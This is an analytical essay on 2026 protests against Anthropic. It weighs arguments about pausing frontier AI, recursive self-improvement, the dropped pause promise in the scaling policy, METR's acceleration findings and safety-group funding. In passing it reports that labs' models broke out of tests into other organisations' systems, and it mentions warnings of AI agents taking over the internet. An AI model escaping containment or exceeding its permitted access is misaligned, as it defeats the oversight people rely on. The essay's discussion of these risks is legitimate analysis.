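In September, after one of Anthropic's researchers resigned in protest, a company spokesperson said that the world would benefit from a "lawful, verifiable way to work together to pace how we release powerful models", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. "Lawful" probably refers to competition law, which restricts what rivals can agree among themselves. The activists want labs to stop training more powerful models, which a slower release schedule would not require. A lab could keep a finished model from customers for a year while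 using it to design the next one. Slower releases would give the public some protection against misuse, but would do little about recursive self-improvement (RSI), which happens inside the labs.

The spokesperson may have chosen the word loosely, because Amodei asked for more that month. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for frontier development itself to slow down and warned that within six to twelve months, AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that could take over the internet. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk echoed his call, while Trump described the fears as "a hoax". Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, called the fears a distraction, but added that if the labs could not contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down".

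Anthropic offered to let outside evaluators work inside the company even if other developers don't, but it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide arrangement, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the prospectus. The evaluators could help verify a joint pause, but they wouldn't slow development by themselves.

In its prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged that letting AI systems design their successors without supervision would be unsafe. It discussed changing its policies "to keep humans in control of frontier model development", as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's $1.7 Trillion IPO Draws Protest Over 'Terrifying' Prospect of AI* reported. It also admitted that AI that helps build new models could pass on faults that are "difficult to detect or remediate", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Mowshowitz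 reads recursive self-improvement (RSI) as the core of the business plan, and says Anthropic told investors it would lose to its rivals without RSI. Callender and Ban RSI want the company to give up RSI, while the company promises to supervise it.

### The argument about less careful rivals

Anthropic's central argument against stopping alone is that less careful developers would then take the lead. It needs four premises:

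1. Other developers would continue if Anthropic stopped.
2. They would be less careful than Anthropic.
3. A catastrophe is less likely if a careful lab is in front.
4. This benefit outweighs any harm Anthropic does by making the race faster.

The activists have no good evidence against the claim that rivals would continue. Anthropic lost ground to OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026 even though it was still building new models. Mowshowitz attributes this partly to customers' dislike of some Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. If Anthropic had stopped building models altogether, customers would presumably have left faster. A few activists hope that if one lab stopped, its example would shame the others into stopping too, but no lab has tried this.

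It is harder to judge whether the rivals are less careful. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas Anthropic's understood the risks well. But he thought neither company was acting responsibly. That summer, both had disclosed that their models had broken out of tests and into other organisations' systems. City AM also relayed a Financial Times report that Britain's AI Security Institute had not received access to one of the Claude models before its release. Anthropic may well be the more careful company, but these cases suggest that the two companies differ less in what they do than in what their staff believe.

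Any lab can also make this argument. Samuel Marks, who leads an AI oversight team at Anthropic, said that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. If the staff of every lab believe their competitors are less responsible, most of them will be wrong, and the labs will all keep racing.

The third premise also has a problem, because a careful lab that doesn't know how to control a superintelligence gains little safety from building it first. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the effort to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), said that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one. Marks said that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both hope more powerful models will work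 out how to make their successors safe, but the activists want to halt this kind of work. A careful lab might also use its lead to slow down near the end, but it would need a long lead, and the third quarter suggests that Anthropic doesn't have one.

Activists' main objection is that Anthropic does harm by taking part in AI development. In a 2025 debate, Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepted that its employees were sincerely worried. He argued that this made things worse, since "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI" (Albergotti, 2025, *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). His opponent, the YouTuber Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to address the safety problem but should approach governments differently. In November 2026, Miles attended the rally outside Anthropic's headquarters.

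The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than it raises it through competition. Nobody has measured these effects well, but a rough calculation illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose Anthropic's presence makes a careful lab 30 percentage points more likely to build superintelligence first, and a careful lab is 10 points less likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic then lowers the risk by 3 points (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03). If its competition makes everyone hurry, and this raises the risk by more than 3 points, the world would be safer without it. Stop AI thinks nobody can control a superintelligence, so its members see no benefit that could offset any acceleration. Anthropic's defenders would estimate a larger benefit, and would add that its safety research and warnings to governments help even if it never builds superintelligence first.

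Anthropic has stopped some work without waiting for its rivals. After the break-ins, it paused some evaluations while it added monitoring, according to *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Nolan reports that it also took steps to pause training. The company said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". The pauses show that Anthropic will accept some delay when it sees a specific fault, but they were too limited to show that it could survive a full stop.

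A full stop would also be very expensive. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, against $131 billion in hand before the share sale. NDTV Profit reports that many of these costs are fixed while revenue depends on how much customers use Claude, so slower growth could put the company at risk of default. Marks cited both commercial pressure and fear of competitors to explain why companies keep building. Anthropic may sincerely believe its argument about rivals, but it would have strong reasons to continue even if that argument were wrong.

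In any case, the argument is no reason to refuse a conditional pause, and it doesn't explain why Amodei could not meet Reichstadter.

### Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation on X in early September 2026, on Monday the 7th according to Nolan and the following day according to Huamani. Coxon had spent three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined earlier that year because of its reputation for safety, according to the newsletter The State of AI. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives".

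His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, Huamani reported. Anthropic did not immediately respond to her, but a spokesperson soon told City AM that the company had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, and pointed to its tests for dangerous abilities and its Responsible Scaling Policy. This was a much fuller answer than any protester is known to have received, probably because a former employee with that many readers was harder to ignore a few weeks before a share sale.

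Coxon asked his colleagues to consider whether to keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or to "call for different conditions". He did not ask them to resign at once. The reports of his resignation don't suggest that the protests prompted it, but he joined one ten weeks later. According to IBTimes UK, he told reporters at the rally on the day of the share sale that it made no difference whether people bought the shares, because the urgent thing was to stop RSI. He said that "at this point, the companies are the problem", and he wanted Anthropic to lobby governments and work with other companies for a complete ban. He thought Anthropic was one of the few organisations that might achieve RSI by 2027.

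### The employees who stayed

Hubinger replied to Coxon's posts while still working at Anthropic. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, adding that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. City AM reports that he considered the risk from current models low and was concerned about a superintelligence that arises from RSI. Callender and Ban RSI fear almost exactly the same thing.

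Marks, who stressed that he was not speaking for the company, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Hubinger and Marks are a small sample, and both work on safety, so they may be more worried than colleagues who build or sell products. Still, their posts make it hard to dismiss the activists' basic fear as ignorance of the technology. Both still worked at Anthropic when they wrote, so they seem to differ from the activists mainly over what someone who believes this should do.

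Other employees have asked for something milder than a halt. By September, more than 1,300 people at the frontier labs, including senior researchers at Anthropic, had signed the July letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for tools that would make it possible to deliberately slow automated AI development. They could sign it without asking their own employer to stop.

There is less evidence of how employees have responded to protesters on the street. Callender says the Anthropic employees he has met were sympathetic, but according to InternetUA he says the same of people he took to be from a16z, a venture capital firm, which suggests he may mistake politeness for sympathy. David Krueger, who spoke at the November rally, doubted that the demonstrations would influence the staff much and said that some of them had "really drunk the Kool-Aid".

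According to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, employees and the founders can together overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But employees hold that power through their shares, which would probably lose much of their value if Anthropic did what the activists ask.

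## Should a comparatively cautious lab be a target at all?

Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, says people ask her why she attacks Anthropic when there are worse AI companies. Many people on X have suggested that she target xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind instead. People on both sides of this dispute often agree about the danger of superintelligence but disagree about how much harm Anthropic does compared with its rivals and how much a protest could change its behavior.

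### The charge of safety-washing

Elmore makes the most hostile case against Anthropic in *Anthropic delenda est*. The title adapts the Roman senator Cato's call for the destruction of Carthage, though Elmore wants to bring Anthropic down through a pause on all frontier AI, and her organisation rules out violence. She considers it evil to build superintelligence without scientific agreement that it is safe and without the public's consent, and she thinks every leading lab is guilty of this. She accuses Anthropic alone of protecting the other labs with its good reputation.

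Elmore argues that many people won't oppose an industry unless all of it is bad, so one company that looks responsible is enough to make them hold back. This makes it harder to pass laws binding every company. She says Anthropic's reputation also attracts idealistic young effective altruists who want to work on safety but end up making models more capable. She blames Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for spreading the idea that researchers can only learn to make AI safe by building it, which she thinks the rest of the industry now uses as an excuse.

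The charge holds only if Anthropic's reputation makes people calmer about AI than they would otherwise be, and Elmore cites no poll or vote to show that it does. The company's warnings may well have the opposite effect. Protesters quote Amodei's estimate of the odds of catastrophe because it is more alarming coming from someone in the business. But a listener could also discount the warning, reasoning that nobody would build something he believed might kill everyone. Nobody seems to have measured which reaction is more common.

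Some of Elmore's other accusations have less evidence behind them. She writes that Amodei planned to start a cold war between the United States and China and win it, but produces no document or witness. She also says that Anthropic takes credit for mild public support of AI laws while its lobbyists work against them in private, which outsiders can hardly check. The Future of Life Institute makes a narrower complaint that doesn't depend on private conversations. It says Anthropic refused to back SB 1047, the Californian AI safety bill of 2024, until legislators had removed key provisions. The institute adds that experts overwhelmingly criticised an Anthropic draft bill that leaked in October 2026, partly because it would weaken the states' own efforts. A company can have honest objections to a bill, but a lab that warns of extinction and then asks for milder rules can expect to lose some trust.

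### Does Anthropic make the race faster?

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, accuses Anthropic of "driving the race" towards recursive self-improvement (RSI). Before founding Anthropic, Amodei co-led the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3, and other companies learned from those models how much they could gain by training bigger ones. Critics in the AI safety community say he and his colleagues brought the race forward by years and then entered it themselves. They also say that some early supporters understood Anthropic would stay just behind the frontier to avoid pushing other labs. In March 2024 it released Claude 3 Opus and claimed the lead. Some employees have replied that staying behind was a strategy at the time and never a promise.

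Defenders of the early work usually say that someone else would soon have done it. That isn't obviously right, because Google had invented the transformer, the design that GPT models use, but hadn't trained anything on the scale of GPT-3. A protest in 2026 can only affect how much Anthropic hurries its rivals now, and with several other serious developers in the field, one company probably matters less than one team did in 2019.

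Whenever Anthropic releases a better model, its competitors have to respond or lose customers, no matter how carefully Anthropic tested that model. Someone could therefore accept that Anthropic is the most careful lab and still think the world would be safer without it.

### How cautious is Anthropic?

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the most systematic comparison of the labs. For the latest edition, published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies in six domains using 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. It uses the US grade scale, on which an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) gives the letter grades of the leading companies, and eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) adds the scores of the top three.

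| Place | Company | Grade | Score out of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 |
| 2 | OpenAI | C | 2.28 |
| 3 | Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 |
| 4 | Meta | Passing | – |
| 5 and 6 | Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai | Passing | – |
| 7 | xAI | F | – |
| 8 | DeepSeek | F | – |
| 9 | Mistral | F | – |

Anthropic came first in five of the six domains. OpenAI beat it only in risk assessment, where the reviewers credited OpenAI with a wider set of tests and more work with outside testers. The institute has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, which it has since publicly condemned. The panel also included David Krueger, who has spoken at two of the protests, and Stuart Russell, who testified for a Stop AI defendant. Individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how either of them graded Anthropic. But the company's first place with a group like this is fairly good evidence that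 it is more cautious than its rivals.

Anthropic's lead is modest, though. It finished 0.38 points ahead of OpenAI and 1.34 points short of an A. In existential safety, the domain that matters most to the protesters, no company got better than a C-, and panel members called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". Several indicators also reward openness, so a company can earn marks for publishing a detailed account of dangerous work that it then carries out.

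The experts considered evidence only up to 3 June, before Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into other organisations' systems and before Amodei called for a slower pace and let outside evaluators in. They had already criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements". On this evidence, someone who wants to protest at the least careful lab would choose Mistral, which came last, or xAI if it has to be an American company. The institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Someone who thinks a lab should be good enough to be trusted with superintelligence has reason to protest at all nine labs.

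### The dropped promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) set out levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised that if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause until they were, whatever its competitors did. It dropped that promise when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, and it no longer commits to pausing if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor.

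Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company felt it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training while others pressed ahead (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic described the change as a practical response to new political and competitive conditions, and denied that it was giving in to the market. It replaced the old promise with commitments to be transparent and to match its rivals' safety efforts. Fortune judged that the new policy constrains Anthropic much less than the old one.

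Kaplan's reason has some force, but Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise and must have known that they might not stop. The number of competitors, how close they were, and whether a government was likely to restrain them could have changed since then. The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to regulate themselves, so Anthropic could no longer count on the federal government to restrain its competitors.

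A promise to pause is mostly useful when it would be hard to keep, and Anthropic withdrew this one about nine months before telling investors that its research might soon accelerate dramatically. Elmore says that the company has twice dropped its commitments because it wanted to violate them. The timing fits her explanation. It also fits Kaplan's, because the question of what to do about rivals becomes pressing only when a pause is close. If Anthropic would otherwise have broken the promise when the time came, withdrawing it openly was arguably better. But Anthropic had asked people to trust it because of the promise, which gives the activists less reason to be reassured.

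According to the institute's index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, and the reviewers thought this had damaged safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic's change makes it more like its rivals, though no worse than them, which weakens the argument for sparing it. The index's first recommendation to Anthropic is to reverse the change.

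Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, reaches a harsher conclusion. She thinks the policy had always focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm chatbots already do, such as through ordinary errors and their use in fraud. In her view, Anthropic was now dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer served its interests, to show that it was "open for business". If she is right, the charge of safety-washing should gradually become weaker, because a company that openly drops its commitments has less of a reputation to hide behind. Elmore accuses Anthropic of both safety-washing and dropping its commitments, and the two charges are consistent only as long as the public hasn't noticed the change.

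Kaplan's objection to stopping alone doesn't apply to the conditional pause the marchers want. Elmore says someone told her that Anthropic couldn't agree to one because it would be "anti-competitive". A public statement by one company isn't obviously an agreement among rivals, although a lawyer might worry that it invites one. But even if Anthropic promised a conditional pause, it could drop that promise as it dropped the earlier one, so activists would still need some way to hold the company to it.

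### Is Anthropic racing towards RSI?

Much of the evidence that Anthropic is pursuing recursive self-improvement comes from what it told investors. Mowshowitz thinks recursive self-improvement is the core of the business plan, and that the prospectus plays down both the danger and what Anthropic would give up for safety.

UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, which relays a TechCrunch story, reports that Anthropic went further in an amended filing. The company warned that AI could speed up its research faster than it could develop and test safeguards. It admitted that it hadn't always noticed such an acceleration promptly and might miss one in the future. It hadn't identified any current model as past its threshold, though it was still evaluating the data.

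The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit to which Anthropic gave access that autumn, spent 11 weeks on the assessment. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers examined test scores for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

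METR's headline figure comes from an index in which Anthropic combines a model's results on many benchmarks. METR found that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The interval understates the uncertainty, because the result also depends on the method. Lorica gives a range from 1.1 to 2.9 for different ways of analysing the benchmarks, and 1.4 when the comparison includes other labs' models. The 1.4 figure could mean that Anthropic has accelerated more than the rest of the industry, or only that METR saw Anthropic's unreleased models but not its rivals'.

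Faster growth in computing power was the obvious alternative explanation, but METR was confident that it wasn't the cause. It put perhaps 80% of the current acceleration down to AI, and stressed that this figure was uncertain, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. Taken at face value, the two numbers imply that Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. (The extra speed is 0.9 of the old rate, and AI accounts for 0.72 of that.)

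Employees who used the most capable internal model thought, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive, but progress has sped up by far less. Either they overestimate the help they get, or most of their extra output goes into things that don't limit progress. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, citing the small sample, the coarse questions and its own earlier research on how poorly calibrated such answers are. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk and that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research.

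People still direct the work, and METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important stages of training. But it saw no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, and it saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. The result surprised many specialists. The blogger Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed things up by only 15% to 30% this year.

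It is harder to say whether Anthropic has crossed its own line. The careers charity 80,000 Hours' podcast episode *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes that line as the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its AI development. In August, Anthropic said it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that Anthropic's models as of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of the policy and the later study, thought Anthropic seemed to have crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

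The measurements can't settle the question, because the estimate of 1.9 is just under the threshold of 2 and the confidence interval extends well to either side. Counting only the speed-up caused by AI would bring the central estimate closer to 1.7. METR's two reviews do show that Anthropic's judgements of its own position need checking, which the company has admitted in its filing.

Tegmark goes further, calling Anthropic "the most guilty of all the AI companies" on RSI. The Future of Life Institute supports him by citing a leaked 2023 pitch to investors, in which Anthropic promised a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching", and METR's finding of a near doubling. This is good evidence that Anthropic has wanted AI to improve AI for years and is making progress. It doesn't show that Anthropic is ahead of other labs, because METR hasn't published a comparable study of any of them. OpenAI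 also aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028.

### Candour as a reason for restraint

That lack of a comparison gives Anthropic's defenders one of their better arguments. Anthropic invited METR's researchers in, gave them unreleased results and let them publish unwelcome conclusions. METR published its study on 5 November, and thirteen days later the Future of Life Institute was citing it as evidence against the company. An executive at a rival lab who saw this could reasonably decide not to invite METR. If other executives do the same, activists will know less about the labs that worry them most.

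No prominent defender of Anthropic seems to have made this argument against the protests. But Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, has explained how the company weighs openness against its drawbacks. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that outsiders struggle to tell how fast AI is progressing because most of the research happens inside the labs, and that METR's work showed why evaluators were a good idea. Anthropic nevertheless redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. McCandlish accepted that this made the study harder to check. His two reasons, neither related to protesters, were that the material was commercially sensitive and that it could give competitors "a roadmap" for going faster.

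Activists have a good answer to the worry about candour. If admitting a danger exempted a company from protest, every lab would admit it and carry on, and the admission would soon mean nothing. Some of the disclosures, such as those in the prospectus, also weren't entirely voluntary. Anthropic has become more open during the year of protests, which is some evidence that pressure won't silence it, though crowds of a few hundred have applied only slight pressure. The activists could reduce the risk without giving up much by crediting Anthropic for letting METR in and demanding that OpenAI and Google DeepMind do the same.

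### Influence inside the company

A related fear is that protests will weaken safety advocates' influence within Anthropic. Managers who feel under attack may stop listening to safety researchers, seeing them as allies of the protesters. The company may also stop answering questions from outside advisers who appear at rallies. This argument also has no well-known proponent, and it is difficult to test because such influence leaves little evidence.

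Elmore's essay unintentionally lends it some support. She suspects that Amodei sometimes supports regulation because he has to worry about how his employees see him. If so, employees who care about safety already have some influence over him, and activists should be careful not to drive them away or make them defensive. Calling their company evil is likely to do that to at least some of them.

On the other hand, whatever influence these employees had did not save the promise to pause. They may have tried to keep it and failed, or they may have agreed with Kaplan. Either way, an activist can reasonably doubt that quiet persuasion is worth protecting by staying silent in public. There is also little sign so far that protests have damaged such persuasion. METR's researchers were inside the company from mid-August to late October, and their access continued after a march stopped outside midway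 through that period.

The protesters and the advisers are mostly different people. One exception is Krueger, who has graded Anthropic for the index and spoken at protests outside its headquarters. The institute relies partly on a voluntary survey of companies, which may answer less fully if they come to see its graders as opponents.

### Who gains if Anthropic weakens?

Activists have few people and little money, so protesting at Anthropic leaves them less time for worse labs. Elmore replies that if activists had targeted only xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and had brought them all down, Anthropic would be "the last one standing" and the activists would have won the race for it. This is a good reason to include Anthropic in a campaign against every lab, but a poor reason to start there, because the same reasoning would apply to any lab the activists left out, and leaving xAI standing would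 be worse.

The opposite and more immediate danger is that protests hurt Anthropic's sales or recruitment, and its customers and engineers simply go elsewhere. Customers who turned away from Claude in its weak third quarter presumably kept using AI. A protest that only moves business from a C+ lab to a C lab does nothing to slow frontier AI development and could make it slightly less safe.

Whether this objection counts against a protest depends on what the protesters demand. It would apply to a boycott of Anthropic and to Guido Reichstadter's demand that the company stop at once whatever its rivals did. It would not apply to a conditional pause, in which every major lab would stop together, or to a law that bound them all. Elmore wants a pause on all frontier AI, so the objection doesn't apply to her goal either, although it may apply to her attacks on one company's reputation.

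### A sum about choosing targets

In a forum discussion comparing the labs, one commenter supposed that an average AI company does 100 units of harm to the future for every dollar it spends. On that scale, the commenter's median guess for Anthropic was 75. They reasoned that Anthropic makes things worse by adding competition, but that a superintelligence under its control would be slightly less likely to kill everyone. Another participant said their own uncertainty ran to orders of magnitude. The numbers are guesses, but they are useful for seeing what the argument depends on.

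If a protest leads a lab to spend one dollar less on frontier development, the benefit depends on where that dollar's worth of business goes.

| What happens to the business | Benefit if an average lab loses it | Benefit if Anthropic loses it |
|---|---|---|
| It disappears | 100 | 75 |
| Half goes to an average rival | 50 | 25 |
| All goes to an average rival | 0 | −25 |

Because Anthropic does less harm per dollar than the average lab, it is the better target in the first row only if the same effort shifts over a third more spending there. In the second row, the effort would have to shift more than twice as much. In the third, a protest at Anthropic does net harm, which grows with the amount of spending it shifts. The benefit and harm of a protest at Anthropic cancel out when three quarters of the business it loses goes to rivals.

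A protest might also change how a lab behaves without making it smaller. If it wins a safeguard that makes each dollar the lab spends 10 units less harmful, the score moves from −100 to −90 at an average lab and from −75 to −65 at Anthropic. The gain is 10 in both cases, regardless of how harmful the lab was to begin with. If both labs spend the same amount and Anthropic is twice as likely to agree, a protest there is worth twice as much. It would be worth even more if rivals would copy the safeguard from Anthropic but not from xAI.

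The choice of target depends heavily on how far a lab will change course under pressure, and activists who favour Anthropic on tactical grounds are betting that it will change more than the others. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute appeals to the company's professed values, saying that it should give up RSI if it is serious about keeping people safe. That appeal would make little sense at Mistral, whose leaders, according to the index, sometimes dismiss the risk altogether. Anthropic also has employees who share the activists' fear, and its founders say that they share it too.

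It is far from certain that Anthropic's caution makes it easier to influence. People who think it wrong to build superintelligence mostly don't take jobs there, so those who do have already heard the activists' argument and found an answer to it. A sceptical executive at another lab might change his mind on learning of the danger, but Amodei already knows of it and has carried on. Anthropic has also told investors that its business depends on what the protesters want it to stop, which must make the larger concessions harder to win. Smaller ones, such as access for evaluators or a conditional promise, look more realistic.

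The commenter's median guess was −75, but they also saw a significant chance, below 50%, that Anthropic was the worst company of all in its actual effects, because its larger but still insufficient interest in safety could give people a false sense of security and prevent good regulation. If that chance were one in three and the true figure were then −150, the average would be −100 (two thirds of −75 plus one third of −150), the same as for an ordinary lab. A modest chance that Elmore is right would therefore be enough to cancel the credit Anthropic gets for being more careful.

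False reassurance also calls for a different kind of protest. If the harm comes from the public's trust, activists can reduce it by persuading the public, without Anthropic's agreement. Activists who want Anthropic to change its behavior have to offer it something in return, and they have nearly nothing to offer but praise. Michaël Trazzi's marchers would presumably applaud the company if it made the promise they want. On Elmore's theory, that applause would do harm by restoring the reputation she is trying to destroy, unless the promise led to a real pause.

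## Where do safety organisations and researchers stand?

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a three-sentence attack on the company with a list of signatories. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while weakening its pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its own interests. It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company".

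CAIS, which Dan Hendrycks runs, also organised the earlier statement on extinction risk that Dario Amodei signed (Dellinger, 2026, *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*).

### Who signed

The National counted at least 80 signatories, and the published list has just over 90 names. Perhaps a third of them work or campaign on AI safety, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the researchers Stephen Casper of Harvard and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also signed. In September, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* had already listed him among nine AI insiders raising the alarm. Some signatories are accelerationists, who want to build AI as fast as possible, including the movement's founder, Guillaume Verdon.

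Many of the signatories had already taken part in the protests. Soares, David Krueger and Will Fithian, the three speakers Michaël Trazzi listed after the march in March, signed. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US also signed, along with the founder and the chief executive of PauseAI, despite the split between the two groups.

Hendrycks presented this breadth as a strength. "People in this coalition disagree on almost everything," he said, as Constantin (2026) reported in *'Not a safe AI company'*. Dellinger thought the organisers had kept the statement so vague that almost anyone could sign it. It only asks people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power, and does not call for a pause, a treaty or a boycott. Elmore, who wants to halt all frontier AI, could therefore sign it alongside Verdon, who mainly fears that Anthropic will use regulation to shut out its competitors. A signature shows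 very little about what someone wants Anthropic to do.

The missing names are harder to interpret. Nobody on the list gives an affiliation with METR, with Redwood Research, which also investigates frontier models, or with Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work. METR depends on the labs for access and needs them to see it as impartial, so it would have reason to stay off the list even if its staff agreed completely. Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon aren't on the list either, though both joined the protest outside Anthropic the next day. Guido Reichstadter and Trazzi are also missing. CAIS may not have asked them, or may have preferred people with better-known titles.

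### The groups that agreed in private

Hendrycks wrote that "numerous" AI safety groups had privately told CAIS that they agreed with the statement but could not sign it without risking relationships or future funding. He added that Anthropic had "almost, but not entirely, captured the ecosystem meant to hold it accountable."

Hendrycks is the only source for this claim, and he didn't name the groups or say how many there were. Petition organisers also have an incentive to suggest that they have silent supporters, and some of the groups may just have been declining politely. No group is known to have publicly confirmed or denied his account. Still, the claim is plausible, because many safety organisations depend on a small number of donors, some of whom own part of Anthropic.

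Dellinger reports only one public refusal, from Nathan Lambert, who founded Trillium Labs and campaigns for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Lambert agreed that Anthropic seeks power and doesn't acknowledge the risks it creates, but found the statement "too strong for my taste". There is no clear record of an AI safety researcher publicly criticising the statement. However, a reader in the safety community raised an objection to an earlier attack on Anthropic that would apply here too. The reader wanted critics who call the company untrustworthy to say whether they are comparing it with other labs, companies in general or some other standard. The statement doesn't say what a safe AI company would look like, or whether any of the labs is one.

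The safety community is more varied than the two camps described in The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, which is hostile to the whole community. In its account, one camp is loyal to Anthropic and wants the right people to win the race, while the other wants to shut the race down. METR and Evan Hubinger do not fit easily into either. METR has criticised Anthropic's risk reports without asking the company to close, and Hubinger shares the activists' fear but still works at Anthropic.

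### The investors who fund safety work

Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led a $124 million funding round for Anthropic in May 2021, according to Amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also invested. Both men give large sums to AI safety, Moskovitz through Coefficient Giving and Tallinn through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, among others. About a year later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried also funded safety work, bought $500 million of Anthropic's non-voting shares.

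Tallinn has defended his approach, which he describes as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He argues that well-known founders have no trouble raising money, so Anthropic would have found other investors if he had refused. He also gives more when he is richer, and thinks his money is most needed in a world where AI advances quickly. But he considers the criticism that someone who fears AI should not invest in it fair. He hesitated at the time and discussed the question with Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI. He says it isn't obvious to him that the world would have been better if he had declined.

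Tallinn agreed with a critic who told him that investing in a company can look like an endorsement and make it socially harder to criticise the company later. Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic for similar reasons. He didn't want to signal approval of its plans or take part in something he thought increased existential risk, and he worried that owning shares would bias him in its favour. Not investing lets Dai criticise the company without facing questions about a financial stake, but it also leaves him without profits from it to donate.

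Tallinn has said his giving is limited because much of his wealth is in shares he can't easily sell. If he still holds his stake in Anthropic, the company's flotation should eventually make it easier to sell. The flotation, which the signatories attacked, may therefore bring more money to safety groups, including some that want Anthropic to stop.

Some of that money already goes to Anthropic's critics. Amuse on X reports that Tallinn's fund recommended more than $2 million in 2025 for the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads. The fund recommended another $516,000 for Encode AI, one of two non-profits that helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*, the July letter from AI company employees. The newsletter cites these grants as a reason to doubt the safety groups' independence, though it acknowledges that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone.

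The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* makes a similar case, partly by tracing donations. One of the letter's organisers gave money to a political committee that gets most of its funds from a group backed mainly by Anthropic. This shows that two donors supported the same committee, but not that one controls the other. The article also wrongly says that Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute. Tegmark chairs the institute, and Anthony Aguirre is its president.

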